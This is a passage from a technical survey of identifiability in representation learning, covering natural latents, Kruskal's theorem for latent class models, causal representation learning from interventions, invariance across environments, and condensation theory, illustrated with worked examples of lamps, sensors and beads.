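The 2021 simulations contain a more extreme violation of mediation. In most of them, each of the five style latents had a 75% chance of changing, so about 76% of pairs shared at least one exact style value (1 − 0.75⁵). When a continuous value has a positive probability of being exactly the same in both views, the mutual information between the views given the content is infinite. The encoders still recovered the content almost perfectly. The style latents were not redundant, because they agreed only some of the time.

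Mediation is sufficient but not necessary for the content to be the largest redundant latent. Under mediation, the views are independent given the content, so any two styles can occur together and nothing beyond the content can be exactly the same in both views. The same conclusion holds under the content theorem's weaker condition, which allows the styles to be related as long as they can vary.

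### A mediator without redundancy

Latent class models, by contrast, assume that a discrete hidden variable mediates between the observables, but they don't require its value to be recoverable from any single observable.

Suppose a lamp is on half the time and several sensors report whether it is on. Each sensor errs independently of the others, is equally likely to err whether the lamp is on or off, and agrees with any other sensor 90% of the time. The learner sees the reports but not the lamp.

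With two sensors, both report "on" 45% of the time and both report "off" 45% of the time. Each of the two possible disagreements occurs 5% of the time. If a fair hidden bit explains these figures and the sensors have error rates e1 and e2, then

(1 − 2e1)(1 − 2e2) = 0.8.

This equation has infinitely many solutions. For example:

| Error rate of sensor 1 | Error rate of sensor 2 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
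| 2% | 8.3% |
| 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 0% |

Each row describes a different binary mediator that fits the data perfectly. In the first row, the hidden bit is the report of sensor 1. Unfair bits with unequal errors give more solutions.

A third sensor adds two more equations of the same form, one for each new pair. Multiplying the two equations that contain e1 and dividing by the third gives

(1 − 2e1)² = 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.8 = 0.8, so e1 ≈ 5.3%.

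The other two error rates must have the same value. The only alternative is to swap the names of the bit's two values, which turns each error rate into 94.7%.

The data also show that the bit is fair. If the reports are written as +1 and −1, the average of the product X1X2X3 is zero, because reversing all three reports leaves their probabilities unchanged. An unfair bit that affected all three sensors would make this average non-zero.

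The hidden bit is still far from redundant. One report leaves about 0.30 bits of uncertainty about it, the entropy of a 5.3% error rate, and even all three reports leave about 0.05 bits. Every combination of reports is possible, so the common part is a constant and no exact natural latent exists.

### Kruskal's theorem

The three-sensor example is a special case of a theorem Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) uses Kruskal's theorem to establish identifiability for a wide range of models.

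Suppose that the hidden variable has r values, called classes, and that three observables are independent given the class. For each observable, make a table with one row per class that lists the probabilities of its possible readings. Let I be the largest number such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If

I1 + I2 + I3 ≥ 2r + 2,

then the joint distribution determines the probability of every class and all three tables, up to the names of the classes. In the sensor example r = 2 and each table has two independent rows, so both sides equal 6.

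Two observables are not enough, however many values they take. Their joint table is a product of matrices, and a matrix usually has many such factorisations. With more than three observables, the learner can combine them into three groups and treat each group as one observable. Allman and colleagues use this grouping to show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 binary observables are enough to identify a model with r classes, for almost all parameter values. Five observables are therefore enough for four classes, and seven are enough for eight.

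The exceptions have probability zero if the parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution. One exception occurs when two classes have the same probability of producing each reading, in which case the data determine only the two classes' combined probability.

Counting parameters can also be misleading. A model with three classes and four binary observables has 14 free parameters, fewer than the 15 free probabilities in the distribution of the observables. But the model's distributions form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values typically fit the same data.

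The method also applies to hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes over time and each observation depends only on the current state. Given the hidden state at one moment, the past, present and future observations are independent, so they serve as the three observables. For almost all parameter values, 2r − 1 consecutive observations are enough to identify a model with r hidden states.

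### What a fixed number of states provides

Kruskal's theorem requires the learner to know r, and Allman and colleagues set aside the problem of finding it. If r isn't fixed, the reports of sensors 1 and 2 together form a mediator with four states. Given these two reports, only the third is uncertain, so all three are conditionally independent. But this mediator doesn't determine the lamp's state, because when the first two reports disagree, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off.

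Wentworth and Lorell's theorem lets Bob use any mediator, including this one. Latent class models obtain uniqueness by restricting his choice.

Even with this restriction, the result is weaker than the content theorem in one respect, because Kruskal's theorem fixes the probabilities in the model but not the value of the latent in each case. Suppose that Alice's bit is the actual state of the lamp, and that Bob's model draws a bit at random with the correct probabilities given the three reports. The two bits have exactly the same statistical relation to the sensors, but they differ about 1.5% of the time, nearly always when the sensors disagree. Two encoders that satisfy the content theorem, by contrast, give outputs that determine each other for every picture.

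### Independent sources seen through noise

Several views can also separate individual latents. In *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019) consider independent sources that two devices measure through different nonlinear mixing functions, both unknown.

In the simplest case, the first device receives the sources exactly and the second receives a noisy version. The noise must affect each source separately before the mixing. The learner uses generalized contrastive learning, with the second view in place of the auxiliary variable u. This substitution is possible because the sources remain independent given the second view.

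The theorem requires the views to be "sufficiently distinct", a condition on the derivatives of log densities similar to the general condition for auxiliary variables. If the views meet this condition and the network has a suitable form, the learner recovers every source from the first view, up to order and element-wise rescaling. Simple additive Gaussian noise does not satisfy the condition for two or more sources, because the second derivatives of its log density are constant.

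When both views are noisy, the learner can undo the mixing but cannot remove the noise. It recovers a noisy version of each source from each view, and it can match the corresponding sources across the two views. Gresele and colleagues describe two ways to approach the true sources, which are to let the noise in one view shrink to zero or to average the results from more and more views. Averaging requires additive noise and further conditions to ensure that the learner uses the same scale for all the views.

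Noise makes it possible to separate the sources because it breaks the exact redundancy between the views. If both devices received the sources without noise, each measurement would be an invertible function of the other, and the second would add no information. The learner would then face the original nonlinear ICA problem, with all its false solutions. A natural latent would exist, but it would contain all the sources as a single block, equivalent to the first measurement.

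### Grouping the observables

The methods described so far look for latents that affect more than one view. *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables* (Morioka and Hyvärinen, 2024) instead divides the observables into groups that have no latents in common, each with its own invertible mixing function. The groups are related only because latents in one group influence latents in another.

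One example is a single cell, with separate groups of measurements for DNA accessibility, gene activity and protein levels. Each group reflects different underlying processes, but these processes influence one another.

The model describes every influence between groups with the same function of two latents, multiplied by a strength that can differ from pair to pair. The theorem makes two main demands:

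- **Distinct connections.** Each latent must have a direct connection to at least one latent in another group, and the patterns of connection strengths within a group must be linearly independent. If two latents in the DNA group had proportional effects on everything in the other groups, and nothing in those groups influenced them, the condition would fail.
- **A sufficiently complex, asymmetric influence.** The function must treat cause and effect differently, and must not split into a simple product of one factor for each latent. This excludes linear relations between Gaussian latents.

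When these conditions hold, the learner recovers each latent up to order and element-wise rescaling, without labels, interventions or changes over time. The latents within a group may depend on one another in any way.

Like Wentworth and Lorell, Morioka and Hyvärinen take the division of the observables as given, but they also require it to separate the latents. The two-camera room does not meet this requirement, because the lamp affects both pictures. Conversely, Morioka and Hyvärinen's model has no exact natural latent unless the groups are independent. Any value of one group's latents can occur with any value of another's, so no informative variable can be computed exactly from each group. Each latent the theorem recovers belongs to a single group.

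## What do interventions and changing environments add?

The theorems on auxiliary variables don't apply when one latent causes another, because the two then remain dependent given the auxiliary variable. Suppose the lamp senses the daylight D and dims as it rises, so that the lamp's brightness is

L = E − D.

Here E is the lamp's own variation, D and E are independent standard Gaussians, and all brightnesses are deviations from their averages. The room's causal graph has an arrow from D to L. A latent's mechanism is the rule that produces it from its direct causes. The learner doesn't know the latents, the arrows, or the mixing function.

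What the learner does have is data from several environments, such as different weeks or experiments. The mixing function stays the same throughout, and each environment differs from a baseline in the mechanism of a single latent. Such a change is an intervention, whether or not anyone made it on purpose. There are three kinds:

- A **perfect intervention** cuts the latent off from its causes. For example, a timer might set the lamp to a random brightness, whatever the daylight.
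- A **do-intervention** is a perfect intervention that fixes the latent at one value.
- A **soft intervention** only changes how the latent depends on its causes. Someone might halve the lamp's sensitivity, so that L = E − D/2.

Unlike the two cameras' pictures, samples from different environments don't come in pairs. A reading taken under the timer has no matching reading of the same moment without the timer.

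### Why dependent latents defeat ICA

ICA can find independent latents even when the causal latents are dependent. In the room, E and D are independent and together determine L. A model with E and D as its latents can therefore compute L from them and produce the same readings. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "spurious ICA solution". With nonlinear mixing, ICA may not find even E and D.

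An intervention on the wrong latent doesn't help. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give a numerical example with two latents, which works as follows for the light sensors. If the sensors read 2L + D and L + 2D, substituting E − D for L gives

X1 = 2E − D and X2 = E + D.

In a cloudier month the variance of D changes, but these equations still hold. A model with independent latents E and D therefore fits both months as well as the true model does. The learner needs an intervention on the lamp to rule out that model with independent latents.

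Squires and colleagues prove a general version for linear mixing and linear relations between the latents. With d latents, one perfect intervention on each is enough to recover the latents and the graph. In the worst case, fewer than d are not enough, but a lucky choice of target can reveal more. For example, if the lamp is the only target, the data still reveal the arrow from daylight to lamp, although preliminary calculations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the numerical parameters remain undetermined.

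### How a change in one mechanism reveals a latent

The timer excludes the false model because a perfect intervention must leave its target independent of the target's former causes. Among candidates for the lamp of the form L* = L + cD, the false latent E is the one with c = 1. Under the timer, L is independent of D, so L* is independent of D only if c = 0.

For nonlinear mixing, von Kügelgen and colleagues divide the density of X in one environment by its density in another. This cancels the Jacobian, as in the proofs for auxiliary variables, and also cancels every mechanism that stayed the same, so only the mechanism that changed is left.

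Suppose two timers set the lamp's brightness at random with variance 1, one with mean 0 and the other with mean 1. The log of the density ratio is then

log p(x | second timer) − log p(x | first timer) = L − ½.

The ratio depends on the lamp alone, so the learner can read the lamp's brightness from it without knowing f. Comparing the first timer with the baseline is less informative, because the baseline mechanism involves daylight:

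log p(x | first timer) − log p(x | baseline) = LD + D²/2.

This is why the theorem for any number of latents uses two perfect interventions on each. The learner must know which two environments share a target, but need not know which latent the target is. The ratio of the target's two densities must also not be constant on any interval. If two latents each had an unchanged distribution within some region, a map could mix them there without changing the data.

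With only two latents, a baseline and one perfect intervention on each latent are enough. Daylight has no causes, so one change in its mechanism gives a ratio that depends on daylight alone. The learner then finds a second latent whose distribution under the timer doesn't depend on daylight. A further condition excludes finely tuned distributions that a model with the two intervention targets swapped would also fit.

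*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into an algorithm. The score is the gradient of the log density, with one entry per latent. An intervention changes only the entries for its target and the target's direct causes, and switching between two perfect interventions on the same target changes only the target's entry. In the timer comparison, the derivative of L − ½ is 1 with respect to L and 0 with respect to D. The algorithm therefore searches for the encoder that makes these changes in the score as sparse as possible. It doesn't require knowing which environments share a target.

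### What soft interventions leave mixed

Halving the lamp's sensitivity changes L from E − D to E − D/2. The candidate L* = L + cD then changes from E + (c − 1)D to E + (c − ½)D. For every c except 1, this change is a valid soft intervention on a latent that daylight influences. If c = 1, the intervention would add an arrow from D to L*. The learner can therefore tell that daylight affects the lamp but can't distinguish the lamp's brightness from that brightness plus a multiple of daylight.

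In a longer chain, adding some of the first latent to the third can create or remove a direct arrow between them. The learner then recovers only which latents are ancestors (direct or indirect causes) of which others.

An even weaker change affects only the lamp's own variation E, for instance by doubling its variance. This also allows c = 1, so we can't tell from the data whether daylight affects the lamp at all. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) calls this a pure noise intervention and shows that if all the interventions are of this type, every causal graph is compatible with the data.

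Nonlinear causal relations reduce the ambiguity, because adding a multiple of daylight no longer preserves the form of the mechanism. When the relations are sufficiently nonlinear and the mixing is linear, Varici and colleagues recover the whole graph from one soft intervention per latent, though each recovered latent may still be mixed with some of its direct causes.

### The main theorems

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) assumes almost nothing about the distribution of the latents but requires the mixing function to be a polynomial. If the learner's decoder is a polynomial of the same degree, its latents can differ from the true ones only by an affine map, since a more complicated relation would raise the degree. A do-intervention then fixes the lamp's brightness, and the learner looks for a coordinate that is constant in that environment.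 This coordinate can't depend on daylight, which still varies, so it must be the lamp's brightness up to shift and scale.

| Source | Mixing | Relations between latents | Interventions on each latent | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect | Latents up to order and scale; graph |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft, not pure noise | Ancestor relations |
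| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Any | One do-intervention | Latents up to order, shift and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Any smooth, injective | Linear, Gaussian | One perfect | Latents up to order and scale; graph |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Any smooth, injective | Linear, Gaussian | One soft, not pure noise | Latents up to a linear map; ancestor relations |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any smooth, invertible | Any, two latents | One perfect | Latents up to order and element-wise rescaling; graph |
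| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any smooth, invertible | Any | Two perfect, in known pairs | Latents up to order and element-wise rescaling; graph |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Any | One perfect | Latents up to order and scale; graph |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Sufficiently nonlinear | One soft | Latents mixed with some direct causes; graph |
| Varici and colleagues | Any smooth, invertible | Any | Two perfect, pairs unknown | Latents up to order and element-wise rescaling; graph |

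The table leaves out technical conditions, and most of the theorems also use a baseline environment. One perfect intervention per latent is generally enough if either the mixing or the latents are restricted. When both are unrestricted, the theorems for more than two latents use two per latent.

*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the linear result to systems with more latents than observables. One perfect intervention per latent is still enough, but the noise must now be non-Gaussian.

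Simulations that satisfy the assumptions mostly agree with the theorems. Buchholz and colleagues trained a network to distinguish each interventional environment from the baseline. With nonlinear mixing, its latents had average correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. Ahuja and colleagues used pictures of two balls, where the mixing isn't polynomial. One do-intervention per latent gave average correlations of 0.33 to 0.43, and nine per latent gave 0.81 to 0.88.

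Even full success leaves the scale of each latent unknown, so the learner can't predict in physical units what an intervention will do. But von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that every equivalent solution gives the same value for the strength of a causal influence, which they measure by the KL divergence between the original distribution and one with the arrow cut.

### Invariance across environments

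Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that many of these theorems depend less on causality than on knowing what stays the same. In their framework, the learner's encoders must preserve a known invariance across data sets and keep all the information in the latents that have it. The learner then recovers those latents as a block. Yao and colleagues show that 30 existing results are special cases, including theorems on views, interventions and time series.

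The type of invariance varies. Two views share the exact values of their content, while an intervention preserves the distribution of every latent that isn't downstream of its target. Intervening on the timer, for example, doesn't change the distribution of daylight. Latents without a known invariance are generally not identifiable, though the learner can recover them if they are independent of the invariant block and the encoder loses no information.

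To test whether the change has to be causal, Yao and colleagues simulated a chain of three latents, Z1 → Z2 → Z3, and replaced Z2 with an independent random value while Z3 still depended on the old one. No real intervention could do this. The distribution of Z1 and Z3 stayed the same, and the learner recovered them with R² scores of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.07 for Z2. So a method for interventional data can recover latents even when the change is not a possible intervention. Recovering the graph still requires causal assumptions, such as that the changes are real interventions.

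The framework doesn't cover everything. Yao and colleagues note that it does not directly include interventional theorems whose proofs follow the auxiliary-variable method.

### How far invariance resembles redundancy

For paired views, the invariance is the redundancy condition itself. Invariance across environments is much weaker. Daylight has the same distribution with and without the timer, but a reading from one week gives no information about the daylight at a particular moment in another. If X1 is one sample from the first environment and X2 is an independent sample from the second, only a constant is redundant over them.

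Distributions can also match by accident. For example, ranking the lamp's brightness within each environment gives a variable that is uniform in both, so it passes the test even though the lamp's distribution changed. The learner can exclude this variable by using the same encoder for both environments, which is reasonable because they share a mixing function.

Second, even a shared encoder can find a false invariant. In the baseline, L has variance 2 and its covariance with D is −1, so L + D/2 has variance 2 + ¼ − 1 = 1.25. Under a timer with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum has variance 1 + ¼ = 1.25. Both distributions are Gaussian with mean zero, so L + D/2 is invariant too. If the learner had paired views that shared the daylight but not the lamp's brightness, L + D/2 would almost never match between the two views.

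Yao and colleagues rule out such coincidences by assuming that every function that depends on another latent breaks the invariance. More environments can also help. For instance, a second timer with variance 4 gives L + D/2 a variance of 4.25.

The observables come closer to redundancy when they are whole data sets instead of single samples. If two large data sets have the same daylight distribution, either one gives a good estimate of that distribution's variance. This shared information describes the environment as a whole.

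### Exchangeable mechanisms

Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, model such information explicitly. A sequence of samples is exchangeable if reordering it doesn't change its joint distribution. De Finetti's theorem then provides a parameter θ such that the samples are independent draws from one distribution once θ is known:

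p(x¹, …, xⁿ) = ∫ p(x¹ | θ) · … · p(xⁿ | θ) p(θ) dθ.

In the room, each month could have its own θ, which describes how cloudy that month is. If θ is the same in every month, all the samples are independent draws from a single distribution, and general identifiability is again impossible.

A causal version of the theorem gives each mechanism its own parameter, independent of the others. Here, one parameter describes the weather and another describes the lamp's response to it. Reizinger and colleagues prove that, for two observed variables, variation in either parameter is enough to determine the causal direction, given a condition that excludes accidental independences. If only the weather changes, the distribution of L given D stays the same from month to month while that of D given L changes, so the arrow runs from D to L.

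Time-contrastive learning, which uses segments of a recording as labels, is a special case. It requires the segments to differ enough, which is impossible if the parameters of the latents are constant. Reizinger and colleagues also show that the data are not enough to determine whether the latents or the mixing changed. For example, doubling the variation in daylight for a month gives the same readings as doubling the effect of daylight on the sensors. Both descriptions satisfy the same variability condition, so the identifiability result applies to both.

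### From natural latents to auxiliary variables

De Finetti's parameter connects the two theories in this setting, though the following derivation is not from these papers. Suppose we choose an environment at random and record two separate batches of m samples each from it, B1 and B2, as the two observables.

1. **Mediation.** Once θ is known, all the samples are independent, so I(B1;B2|θ) = 0.
2. **Approximate redundancy.** Suppose θ has finitely many values, each of which gives a different distribution of X. A large batch then almost determines θ, so H(θ|B1) and H(θ|B2) are close to zero.

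The parameter is therefore approximately a natural latent over the two batches. For example, suppose clear and cloudy months are equally common, and a sensor reads "bright" 80% of the time in clear months and 20% in cloudy ones.

| Readings in a batch | Remaining uncertainty about the month, H(θ\|B1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits |
| 10 | 0.07 bits |
| 20 | 0.006 bits |

If θ can take any value in a range, a batch gives only an estimate of it, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m. So only a rounded version of θ is nearly redundant, as with the bias of the die.

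The daylight at the moment of one reading is not part of this natural latent, because a learner can't infer it from the other batch. But θ can help recover it by serving as the auxiliary variable u. Natural latent theory fixes θ only up to relabelling, which is enough because u is only a label. A learner could therefore estimate each environment's label from batches, then use nonlinear ICA to recover each sample's latents.

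The second step adds the assumptions of nonlinear ICA, including enough different environments and latents that are independent within each one. The environment must also affect the observables only through the latents, an assumption that *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* makes explicit. The learner also has to know which samples came from the same environment, because without this information the impossibility results would still apply.

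A lamp that responds to daylight violates the independence assumption, so the learner needs the theorems on interventions, where θ indicates which environments differ. The natural latent contains the parameters of all the mechanisms together and doesn't separate the weather from the lamp's settings.

### Causal direction

Natural latent theory uses a single joint distribution of the observables, so it can't determine the direction of an arrow that this distribution leaves open. The lamp and daylight are an example. Instead of L = E − D, a model could draw L first, with variance 2, and then set

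D = −L/2 + E′,

where E′ is an independent Gaussian with variance ½. This gives exactly the same joint distribution of L and D, and therefore of any pictures or readings computed from them. Every natural latent is the same in both models.

The models differ in what the timer affects. In the first, it doesn't affect the daylight, while in the second, making the lamp brighter would darken the sky. A single experiment can distinguish the models, but the mediation and redundancy conditions contain no information about its result.

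### A test with real light

Most experiments on these methods use data simulated to match the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a physical apparatus, a tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. The experimenters control the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. These five inputs are the true latents, and the pictures and sensor readings are the observables.

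The mixing is relatively simple. The pictures' brightness is roughly proportional to the lights' brightness until the camera is overexposed, and the filters dim the light according to the angle between them. Reflections from the frames also show each filter's own angle, so different inputs give different pictures. A network trained with the true input values could recover all five inputs. A computer program set the causal relations between the inputs, so the experiment tested assumptions about the mixing, not about real causal structure.

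Gamella and colleagues tested three methods, each on real data and on data from a simulator without noise:

- **Contrastive learning from interventions.** The method of Buchholz and colleagues received 10,000 pictures from each of six environments. The average correlation between its latents and the true inputs was 0.89 on simulated data but only 0.29 on real data. The average number of errors in the graph rose from 2.0 to 7.6, and five training runs gave very different graphs.
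- **Multiview learning.** This method tries to recover the latents that two views share. It recovered the colours from the pictures and the light sensors. It failed to recover the filter angles from the pictures and the angle sensors, even though those sensors measure the angles almost directly.
- **CITRIS**, a method for time series in which the learner knows the target of each intervention. The average R² between each input and its assigned latents was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data.

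Noise probably explains the first failure, because the method worked on the simulator. The light source flickers, the sensors add errors, and the filter angles change the relative strength of the two. Buchholz and colleagues extend their theory to independent noise added to the observations, but the noise in the tunnel doesn't have this form.

The other two methods did about as badly without noise as with it, so noise can't be the main explanation. In the multiview method, the encoders for the angle sensors worked, but the encoder for the pictures didn't capture the angles. A network with the same architecture did capture them when trained with the correct answers, which suggests that the problem was the training objective rather than the network's capacity. Gamella and colleagues have no definite explanation for CITRIS's poor performance. They also left out the original paper's procedure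 for choosing the best model, because it requires the true latents.

The theorems assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so these failures don't contradict them. But the failures do show that a proof of identifiability does not guarantee a method that works in practice, even for a system with five inputs. Gamella and colleagues searched over many training settings, reproduced the original synthetic experiments and consulted the methods' developers. After discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the invariance paper, they corrected a statement about the R² score and clarified that different inputs produce different images. The corrected version still reports that all three methods failed.

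*CausalVerse* (2025) tests a range of methods on realistic simulated scenes whose true latents and causal relations are known. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the tunnel data to predict how the red light affects one of the sensors. Its model receives the colour settings as inputs, so the results don't show whether a method could discover them from pictures.

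## Is one whole variable recovered, or its separate components?

With an intervention on each latent, a learner can recover the lamp's brightness and the daylight separately. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem determines a natural latent only up to a one-to-one relabelling of its values. If the latent contains several quantities, the relabelling can mix them, so the theorem does not separate them.

### Colour and shape

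Suppose the beads on a necklace all have the same colour, either red or blue, and the same shape, either round or square. Each bead is an observable, and its scratches are independent of those on the other beads. Any one bead reveals the colour and shape of all of them. Once both are known, one bead gives no further information about another. The pair (colour, shape) is therefore a natural latent over the beads.

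The colour-shape pair has four values, so there are 4! = 24 ways to relabel it, all equally natural. One of them describes a necklace by its colour and a "match" bit, which is 1 for red-round and blue-square necklaces and 0 for the other two kinds. Colour and the match bit together determine shape, but shape is no longer one of the coordinates.

Component-wise identifiability would allow only 8 of the 24 relabellings, because the two coordinates can change places and each can swap its two values (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). The other 16 mix colour with shape.

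Colour alone and the match bit are each redundant too, since any bead reveals them. Up to relabelling, there are 15 different functions of the pair, including the constant and the pair itself. All 15 are redundant and only the whole pair mediates, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer colour to the match bit.

Assuming that the components are independent sometimes makes it possible to recover them separately. Suppose colour and shape are independent, with 90% of necklaces red and 80% round. The match bit, which is 1 for necklaces that are red and round or blue and not round, is then 1 for 80% of red necklaces but only 20% of blue ones, so it depends on colour. It also depends on shape. A search for two independent bits would therefore find colour and shape. If both colours and both shapes were equally common, any two of the three bits would be independent, and the search could not single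 out colour and shape. For continuous latents, the rotation construction shows that independence alone is never enough.

A natural latent's uniqueness thus resembles block-identifiability with everything in a single block. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly stricter definition, which requires the recovered block to be a smooth, invertible function of the true one and to have the same number of coordinates. A relabelling of a natural latent need not be smooth, so it can change the number of coordinates. For example, if colour were 0.37 and shape 0.52 on continuous scales, a relabelling could interleave the digits to give the single number 0.3572.

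When a block contains just one latent, block-identifiability and component-wise identifiability are the same. A learner can therefore recover separate components by finding smaller blocks until each contains one latent, for example by using sets of observables that share different latents.

### Views that depend on different latents

Yao, Xu and colleagues consider views that each depend on only some of the latents. For example, an X-ray may show a broken bone while a blood sample shows an infection. View k is X_k = f_k(Z_{S_k}), where S_k indexes the latents it depends on and f_k is smooth and invertible. The latents have a density that is positive almost everywhere, and they may influence one another.

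The content of any set of two or more views is the group of latents that all the views depend on. The first theorem extends the two-view result to such a set, showing that encoders trained to give matching, high-entropy outputs recover the content as a block.

Four views form 11 sets of two or more, and training separate encoders for each set becomes impractical as the number of views grows. The second theorem uses one encoder per view, together with lists of zeros and ones that select the coordinates belonging to each shared block. A penalty favours selecting as many coordinates as possible, so the method doesn't need the size of each block as an input, though it does need the number of latents that affect each view. The method applies the entropy term to a further transformation of the encoder's output, because maximising the entropy of the output itself would force its coordinates to be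 independent, and the true latents may be dependent.

Yao and colleagues then give three rules for deriving new blocks from two recovered blocks, A and B:

- **Intersection.** The learner can recover the latents that belong to both blocks.
- **Complement.** The learner can recover the latents in A but not in B if they are independent of those in both.
- **Union.** The learner can recover all the latents in A or B if the shared part and the two remainders are mutually independent.

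Suppose three cameras all see the lamp, L, but only cameras 1 and 2 see a clock, K. Each camera also has its own exposure. The clock rules out a natural latent over all three pictures, since picture 3 doesn't show it.

The theorem still applies to smaller sets of views. Cameras 1 and 3 share only the lamp, so the learner recovers L up to an invertible rescaling. Cameras 1 and 2 share the block (L, K). If the clock reading is independent of the lamp, the complement rule isolates K. If people switch the lamp on in the evening, the clock reading and the lamp are dependent, and the theorem guarantees recovery of only L and the block (L, K).

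The rules can't separate some latents. In Yao and colleagues' main example, four views each depend on latents 1 and 2 and on three of latents 3 to 6. Intersecting the views' sets of latents gives the blocks {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {1, 2, 6}. With enough independence, the complement rule then isolates each of latents 3 to 6. Latents 1 and 2 stay together because both affect every view.

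The complement rule appears to need a further assumption when the complement contains more than one latent. The following example is not from the paper. Let block A contain C, E1 and E2, which are independent standard Gaussians, and let block B contain only C. Rotate the pair (E1, E2) by an angle equal to C. The rotated pair has the same distribution for every value of C, so it is also independent of C, and together with C it determines everything in A. But it isn't a function of E1 and E2 alone. A method that requires only independence could return either pair. This problem doesn't arise with a single continuous latent, as in the camera example, because a smooth, invertible map can't rotate a single coordinate.

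The union rule, by contrast, does not require independence under the looser sense of recovery used in natural latent theory, because the two recovered blocks together determine their union and contain nothing else. Independence matters only for finding a representation without duplicate coordinates.

In simulations of the four-view example with independent latents, the learned blocks explained almost all the variation in the shared latents and almost none in the others. Separating individual factors in images was harder. On two image data sets, Yao and colleagues' method scored 0.42 and 0.30 on a measure of disentanglement where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.11 and 0.09 for an earlier autoencoder. The researchers list discrete latents and finite samples as gaps between theory and practice.

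### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) also relies on which observables share which information, but it doesn't assume continuous latents or smooth mixing. It labels each latent with the set of observables the latent contributes to. Abram Demski's *Condensation & Relevance* (2026) compares this labelling to a card catalogue that shows which books to retrieve for a particular question.

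For every non-empty set A of observables there is a latent Y_A, which may be constant. The latents that contribute to an observable must together determine it. A query B is also a set of observables, and answering it means reading every latent that contributes to at least one member of B. The cost is the **conditioned score**:

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents above Y_A), summed over every A that overlaps B.

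The latents above Y_A are those whose sets contain A and at least one more observable. Anyone who reads Y_A also reads these, so the score includes only the information Y_A adds to them. The score is never below H(X_B), the entropy of the observables in the query, because the latents read for the query must determine those observables. A condensation is perfect if its score equals H(X_B) for every query.

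To apply this to the three cameras, let the lamp, the clock and each exposure be independent fair bits. The table compares three arrangements, with all figures in bits.

| Query | Entropy | Lamp at {1, 2, 3}, clock at {1, 2} | Lamp and clock at {1, 2, 3} | Each picture stored whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Picture 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Pictures 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
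| Pictures 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The first two arrangements store each exposure with its own picture. Only the first is perfect. The second requires reading the clock to answer a question about picture 3, which doesn't show the clock. The third stores the lamp three times and the clock twice.

A condensation is perfect exactly when it satisfies two conditions:

- Each latent is a function of every single observable that it contributes to.
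- Given the latents above it, each latent is independent of all the others except those below it.

The first condition is a form of redundancy and the second is a form of mediation, but both now apply to many latents with different sets of observables.

For any two perfect condensations of the same observables, Y_A together with all the latents above it in one condensation determines the corresponding collection in the other, and vice versa. The theorem does not guarantee that the two versions of Y_A determine each other by themselves.

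An example in *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) shows why. A coin toss sets the topic to animals or tools. Three words are then chosen independently, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. A perfect condensation stores the topic in a variable shared by all three words, and one further bit separately for each word. That bit could group "cat" with "hammer" and "dog" with "saw", or "cat" with "saw" and "dog" with "hammer". Neither version determines the other, but either one, together with the topic, determines the word.

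### From natural latents to condensation and back

Proofs published in 2026 connect the two theories in both directions. A natural latent Λ gives a perfect condensation if Λ is stored with all the observables, each X_i is stored by itself and every other latent is constant. The score for a query B is then

H(Λ) + Σ H(X_i | Λ) = H(Λ) + H(X_B | Λ) = H(X_B, Λ) = H(X_B),

where the sum covers the observables in B. The first step uses mediation and the last uses redundancy.

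In the other direction, for any set of observables in a perfect condensation, the collection of all latents that contribute to more than one of them mediates between them. The collection is also redundant in the weak sense, meaning that it can still be computed after any one of the chosen observables is removed. For the three cameras, it consists of the lamp and the clock. The collection is redundant in the strong sense if no information is shared by only some of the chosen observables. The clock violates this condition when all three pictures are chosen, but not when only pictures 1 and 2 are.

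The uniqueness of natural latents is therefore a special case of the agreement between condensations. For three observables, this agreement also follows from Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. The derivation below is not from these sources.

1. **Pairs.** In a perfect condensation, the latents that contribute to both X1 and X2 are Y₁₂ and Y₁₂₃. They are functions of X1 and of X2, and once they are known, the remaining latents behind X1 are independent of those behind X2. So (Y₁₂, Y₁₂₃) is a natural latent over X1 and X2. A second perfect condensation gives another natural latent over the same pair, and the two must determine each other.
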